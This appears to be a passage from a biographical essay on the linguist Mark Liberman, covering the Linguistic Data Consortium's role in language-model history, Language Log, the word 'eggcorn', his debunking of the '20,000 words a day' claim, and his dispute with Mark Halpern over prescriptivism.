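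With an aligner, a phonetician who wants to measure a vowel can go straight to every example of it instead of marking each one by hand. This makes it practical to study hours of speech from many people, whereas Liberman's Igbo study relied on a single speaker. Other researchers built the Penn aligner into a service called Forced Alignment and Vowel Extraction, which, according to the biography, revolutionised research on pronunciation and on how speech varies between social groups. Award biographies tend to be generous, but the aligner does save labour. Liberman also works on clinical uses of linguistic analysis, and the LDC is now expanding its research on problems in medicine and education.

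### Would large language models exist without it?

In October 2026 Liberman made a much bigger claim for the LDC, that modern large language models "wouldn't exist without the LDC". *Penn's Linguistic Data Consortium, Built Over 35 Years, Shaped Modern AI* (2026), a short news item based on the university's magazine *Penn Today*, quotes the remark but doesn't give his reasons.

The claim is hard to defend as a statement about training data. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. PYMNTS's *AI Explained* describes several collections that developers have used. One, the Pile, combines English text from 22 sources, including academic papers and computer code, and two others, mC4 and OSCAR, cover more than 100 languages. None of these came from the LDC. Church and Liberman themselves pointed out in 2021 that the new models could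 learn from plain text without manual annotation, which is a large part of what the LDC provides.

The claim makes more sense as history, because large language models grew out of earlier statistical work on speech and translation that relied heavily on shared corpora. Researchers also needed to compare language models, and for many years a standard test used *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank, which the LDC distributes. OpenAI still reported results on it for GPT-2 and GPT-3. If shared tests helped persuade researchers that neural networks worked, as Church and Liberman believe, the LDC deserves some of the credit for that too.

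But "wouldn't exist" seems too strong, because somebody else would probably have done the job. DARPA's evaluations, TIMIT, ATIS and Switchboard all began before the LDC. Other institutions competed to host the consortium, so DARPA would probably have paid one of them if Penn had not applied. The volunteer collection was already distributing text, and around the same time the ICAME Journal, a periodical for corpus linguists, carried notices of an International Corpus of English and a National Center for Machine-Readable Texts. Europe had its own distributor, the European Language Resources Association, by 1995. By 1997, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian, the LDC was one of eight such programmes in the United States.

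Any of these alternatives might have been worse. Liberman had unusual experience of both the research and the tedious work of handling licences and tapes, and a worse-run consortium might have set the field back by some years. But the web would still have grown and computers become faster. The LDC probably helped language models arrive sooner, though nobody has measured by how much.

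## What is Language Log, and how has Liberman used it?

Language Log is a blog about language, written mostly by academic linguists for a general audience. Liberman started it on 28 July 2003 with Geoffrey Pullum, then a linguist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In The Penn Gazette's *What Linguists Talk About When They Talk about Language*, Liberman explained that he already spent a lot of time emailing friends about things that interested them, and thought doing the same in public would be an interesting experiment. By that September, according to Language Hat's *Language Log* (2003), the blog's writers were Pullum, Liberman, Steven Bird and Chris Potts.

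Language Log soon had far more readers than most linguists reach. The Gazette reported over six million page views in the first three years. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Language Log* article gives about 9,500 visits a day in August 2007, and by June 2011 the figure was almost 21,000. In May 2006, Liberman and Pullum published a selection of posts as a book, *Far from the Madding Gerund*. The blog had about 5,000 posts when Liberman moved it to new software (Liberman 2008). In 2009, the Linguistic Society of America gave the blog its award for bringing linguistics to the public.

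Some of the posts are jokes with a bit of linguistics in them, such as Pullum's attacks on the opening sentences of Dan Brown's novels. Liberman told the Gazette that he was most pleased with his more scientific posts, but he also wrote about politics and history. When a New Jersey mayor called for a boycott of McDonald's because it was friendly to Spanish speakers, Liberman quoted Benjamin Franklin's similar complaint that Germans were imposing their language on Pennsylvania. Liberman concluded that the current anxiety about English was exaggerated.

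### Who invented "eggcorn"?

The blog also gave English the word "eggcorn", for a mistake in which someone replaces a word or phrase with one that sounds the same or nearly the same and makes sense in its own way. A common example is "free reign" for "free rein". The original phrase refers to letting a horse go where it likes, and a king who reigns freely can also do as he likes.

Potts had told Liberman about a woman who wrote "egg corns" for "acorns". Liberman (2003), in *Egg corns*, compared this with three kinds of error that already had names:

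- In a **folk etymology**, a whole community adopts the new form, as English speakers did when they turned the Italian *girasole* into the "Jerusalem" of "Jerusalem artichoke". Only one woman had written "egg corns".
- In a **malapropism**, the two words are merely similar, like "allegory" and "alligator". "Egg corn" and "acorn" can sound identical, especially for Americans who pronounce "beg" with the first vowel of "bagel".
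- A **mondegreen** is a mishearing of a song or poem.

None of them fitted, so he asked for a better term. A week later he added Pullum's suggestion to call such mistakes "egg corns". Pullum proposed naming the category after one of its members, just as the word "mondegreen" is itself a mondegreen.

Potts supplied the example, Liberman realized that it needed a name, and Pullum provided one. The *American Heritage Dictionary* credits Pullum with coining "eggcorn", according to Ben Zimmer's 2011 Language Log post *Another milestone for "eggcorn"*. The *Oxford English Dictionary* had added the word a year earlier. Zimmer was particularly pleased that the American definition requires the new version of a word or phrase to have a plausible explanation. Liberman didn't mention this requirement in his original post, but it is now the main difference between eggcorns and ordinary spelling mistakes.

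### Checking what the papers say

Many of Liberman's posts examine claims about language in newspapers and popular books. He thinks people are too confident about language because they can talk, which he compares to claiming expertise in genetics because you have DNA. He usually traces a claim to its source and then, if he can, counts something in a corpus. Another blogger named this style of debunking "the Full Liberman", according to Language Hat's *The Lousy Linguist*.

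Sometimes the first step is enough, as when the BBC suggested that pronouncing umlauts makes Germans grumpy. Liberman looked into it and concluded that a reporter had made the story up out of "some scraps of science".

Counting can also correct an obvious but wrong explanation. In a 2004 presidential debate, John Kerry's sentences were 17.7% longer than George W. Bush's. As Liberman recalled in Language Log (2006), this was mostly because Kerry fitted more words into the same amount of time, 7,136 against 6,165. He used 468 sentences to Bush's 476, a difference of under 2%, although one might expect longer sentences in equal time to mean far fewer of them.

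### Twenty thousand words a day

The best example of his method began in a bookshop in 2006. The jacket of *The Female Brain*, by the psychiatrist Louann Brizendine, stated that a woman uses about 20,000 words a day and a man about 7,000. Liberman assumed he had missed a new study. The book looked well researched, with 90 pages of notes and references for 185 pages of text.

In Language Log's *Sex-linked lexical budgets* (2006), he described what he found when he looked for the study. Many people had made similar claims, but their numbers varied widely. A psychiatrist quoted in *Psychology Today* gave women 7,000 words and men 2,000. A golf magazine gave 30,000 and 12,000, and the Christian broadcaster James Dobson gave 50,000 and 25,000. Nobody seemed to have counted any words. One book on counselling offenders did cite a source, but it was a pamphlet for marriage counsellors to hand out.

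Several versions also treated the number as a daily allowance, so that the husband uses up his words at work and comes home with none left, while his wife still has thousands. Liberman thought this idea was odd enough that the versions probably had a common origin. He guessed that a marriage counsellor had invented it about 15 years earlier as a sort of parable. A reader later remembered hearing Dobson use the example on the radio in the mid-1980s, so it is probably somewhat older than Liberman guessed.

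Liberman then found the claim in the body of Brizendine's book, where the references included a 1997 self-help book by Allan Pease and Alan Garner. Pease gave other figures in a later book with Barbara Pease, which put women at only 6,000 to 8,000 words a day but added other vocal sounds, facial expressions and gestures for a total of more than 20,000 "communications". The total for men was about 7,000. These totals are suspiciously close to Brizendine's figures, so hers may have started as counts of words and gestures together.

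Liberman also looked for data, since a claim without a source could still be true. A 1993 review had found that in most studies men talked more than women or there was no difference. But he pointed out that these studies covered only periods when people were supposed to be interacting, so men might still go silent for the rest of the day.

The British National Corpus was more useful because it included conversations recorded by 153 volunteers, who carried tape recorders for two days. Published counts gave the words spoken by everyone on the tapes, including the people the volunteers talked to. Liberman's estimate took three steps:

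1. He divided the 4,552,555 words by 153 volunteers and two days, which gave 14,878 words spoken or heard per volunteer per day.
2. He calculated that the average female speaker on the tapes had produced 1.45 times as many words as the average male speaker.
3. He assumed that volunteers spoke half of the words in their conversations, and split the 14,878 in that ratio. This gave 8,805 words a day for women and 6,073 for men.

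He called the estimate "doubly indirect" and thought both numbers were rather low. At normal conversational speed, 15,000 words take only about an hour and a quarter to say, so the volunteers had perhaps switched their recorders off for much of the day. The estimate put women ahead, but by a much smaller margin than the one in Brizendine's book.

Liberman's analysis of nearly 6,000 telephone conversations suggested the opposite. He summarised the result in *The new fashion for biological determinism*, an interview he posted on Language Log in 2008. In 100 conversations between a man and a woman, the man would talk more in about 54 and the woman in about 46. These figures measure who talks more during a call, not how many words each person uses in a day.

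### Two better studies

Psychologists soon produced the direct evidence that Liberman had lacked. In *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?*, Mehl, Vazire and colleagues (2007) cited his post and noted the problem with the British tape recorders. Their own device automatically recorded 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, or about 4% of the day, and wearers couldn't tell when it was running. The researchers transcribed the wearers' words and scaled up the counts to an average of 17 waking hours.

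They used recordings of 396 students, 210 women and 186 men, in six samples from the United States and Mexico. The women averaged 16,215 words a day and the men 15,669. Women talked more in three of the samples and men in the other three. The overall difference of 546 words was not statistically significant, and it was tiny compared with the differences between individuals. Scientific American's *Gender Jabber* reported that the quietest person in the study used about 500 words a day and the most talkative about 47,000; both were men.

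Mehl and colleagues concluded that the stereotype of the talkative woman was unfounded, which was a broad conclusion to draw from a study of students. They reasonably argued that a biological difference should show up in students too, but a difference due to how people live might only appear later in life.

Some of the same researchers tested this in Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* They had 2,197 participants, more than five times as many as in 2007, and about 631,000 recordings from 22 samples. The University of Arizona's *Do women talk more than men?* adds that the participants came from four countries and were between 10 and 94 years old. The table compares the averages with the earlier figures:

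| Source | Women | Men | Women's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brizendine's book, 2006 | 20,000 | 7,000 | 186% |
| Liberman's estimate, 2006 | 8,805 | 6,073 | 45% |
| Mehl and colleagues, 2007 | 16,215 | 15,669 | 3% |
| Tidwell and colleagues, 2025 | 13,349 | 11,950 | 12% |

When the researchers divided the participants by age, they found a significant difference only among those aged 25 to 64, a range the 2007 study had missed. They suggested that women in this group may talk more because they spend more time with children and other people who need care, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

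Liberman's criticism of the original claim has held up very well. Nobody has found anything close to a threefold difference in how much men and women talk, and he predicted in 2006 that the variation within each sex would be far larger than the difference between their averages. The 2007 study's conclusion has held up less well, since women do seem to talk somewhat more than men in middle age. Liberman's rough estimate from the British tapes was too large, but it did show women talking more.

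Liberman did not blame only journalists for such stories. In the 2008 interview, he said they mostly rely on press releases, and that university publicists and sometimes the scientists themselves help to exaggerate the results. A typical exaggeration turns a small difference between two averages into a statement about all men and all women. By November 2025, when Language Log's *Gendered word counts again* (2025) listed 20 earlier posts on the subject, the claim had mostly disappeared from the news.

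### "Um" and "uh"

Liberman's blog posts have also led to new research. Language Log's *Male and female word usage* (2014) compared the words men and women used in Switchboard and Fisher, two collections of telephone conversations from the LDC. It advised readers to keep an open mind about whether differences in laughter and hesitation were innate or learned. Liberman had become especially interested in the hesitation sounds "um" and "uh", and wrote a series of posts about who used which.

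Linguists working on other languages joined in, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Mark Liberman* page lists the resulting 2016 paper, by Martijn Wieling, Liberman and four others. The researchers found that "um" was becoming more common relative to "uh" in English, Dutch, German, Norwegian, Danish and Faroese, and that women and more educated speakers were generally ahead in the change. It is strange for several languages to change in the same way at once, in a sound most speakers hardly notice making. The researchers offered several possible explanations but didn't settle on one.

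### Who decides how people should use language?

Language Log's writers have often criticised prescriptivists, people who lay down rules for how others should speak and write. Liberman told the Gazette that prescriptivists often denounce as new a usage that is older than the one they prefer. One of the more serious replies came from Mark Halpern, who had defended prescriptivism in *The Atlantic* in 1997 and attacked many prominent linguists in his book *Language and Human Nature*.

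Liberman discussed Halpern's book in the Language Log post *Progress and its enemies* on 16 February 2009. Most of the post was about Halpern's dislike of the word "progressive", which Halpern thought unfairly made one side's political views sound virtuous. Liberman replied that people can hardly be expected to choose unflattering names for their own politics. As usual, he also counted words, and found that Halpern mentioned Noam Chomsky on 30 pages but used "verb" only eight times and "phoneme" not at all.

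The more important argument started in the comments, where a reader quoted a question from Halpern's *Atlantic* article about what language would become if outsiders stopped meddling with it. Liberman found the question peculiar, because nearly all languages have developed without prescriptive guidance for nearly all of history. His "admittedly unfair" list of examples included Homeric Greek, Dante's Italian and Elizabethan English. When another reader objected that people have always corrected each other's speech, he answered that such norms normally develop within a community without anyone designing them.

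Halpern sent a reply in eleven points, which Liberman published in full as a guest post. Halpern (2009), in *Mark Halpern on Language Log*, complained that most of the commenters hadn't read his book, and asked what the word counts were supposed to prove, since he hadn't set out to write a textbook. He said Liberman had misunderstood the question, which was how linguists who call prescriptivists meddlers in a natural process know where that process leads, and why the result would be better. He called Liberman's statement about nearly all languages "breathtaking in its assumption of omniscience", and pointed out that scholars have been regularising languages at least since Pāṇini, the ancient grammarian of Sanskrit.

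He mainly argued that linguists have no special authority over how people *should* use language. He claimed none for himself, and said he gave reasons for his recommendations, which readers were free to reject. In a later comment he added that people need advice about usage because they want others to understand and respect them.

Halpern was right that finding out how many people use "infer" to mean "imply" doesn't settle whether a careful writer should do so. Liberman's examples show that a language can produce great literature without prescriptivists, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks English would collapse without them, but they don't show that any particular piece of advice is bad. Two of the examples were also weaker than they looked because, as the commenter Bill Walderman noted, later scholars heavily edited the texts of Homer and the Hebrew Bible.

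But prescriptivists rarely just give advice. They also claim that a usage is new, that good writers avoid it or that it causes confusion, and linguists can check all of these claims. Liberman had conceded part of Halpern's historical point before the reply arrived, by describing Pāṇini's grammar as prescriptive "of a sort". He had also said that the book contained some interesting ideas he might write about another time, and Halpern complained, with some justice, that Liberman hadn't yet discussed any of them. In the long discussion under the guest post, Liberman left most of the arguing to his readers.
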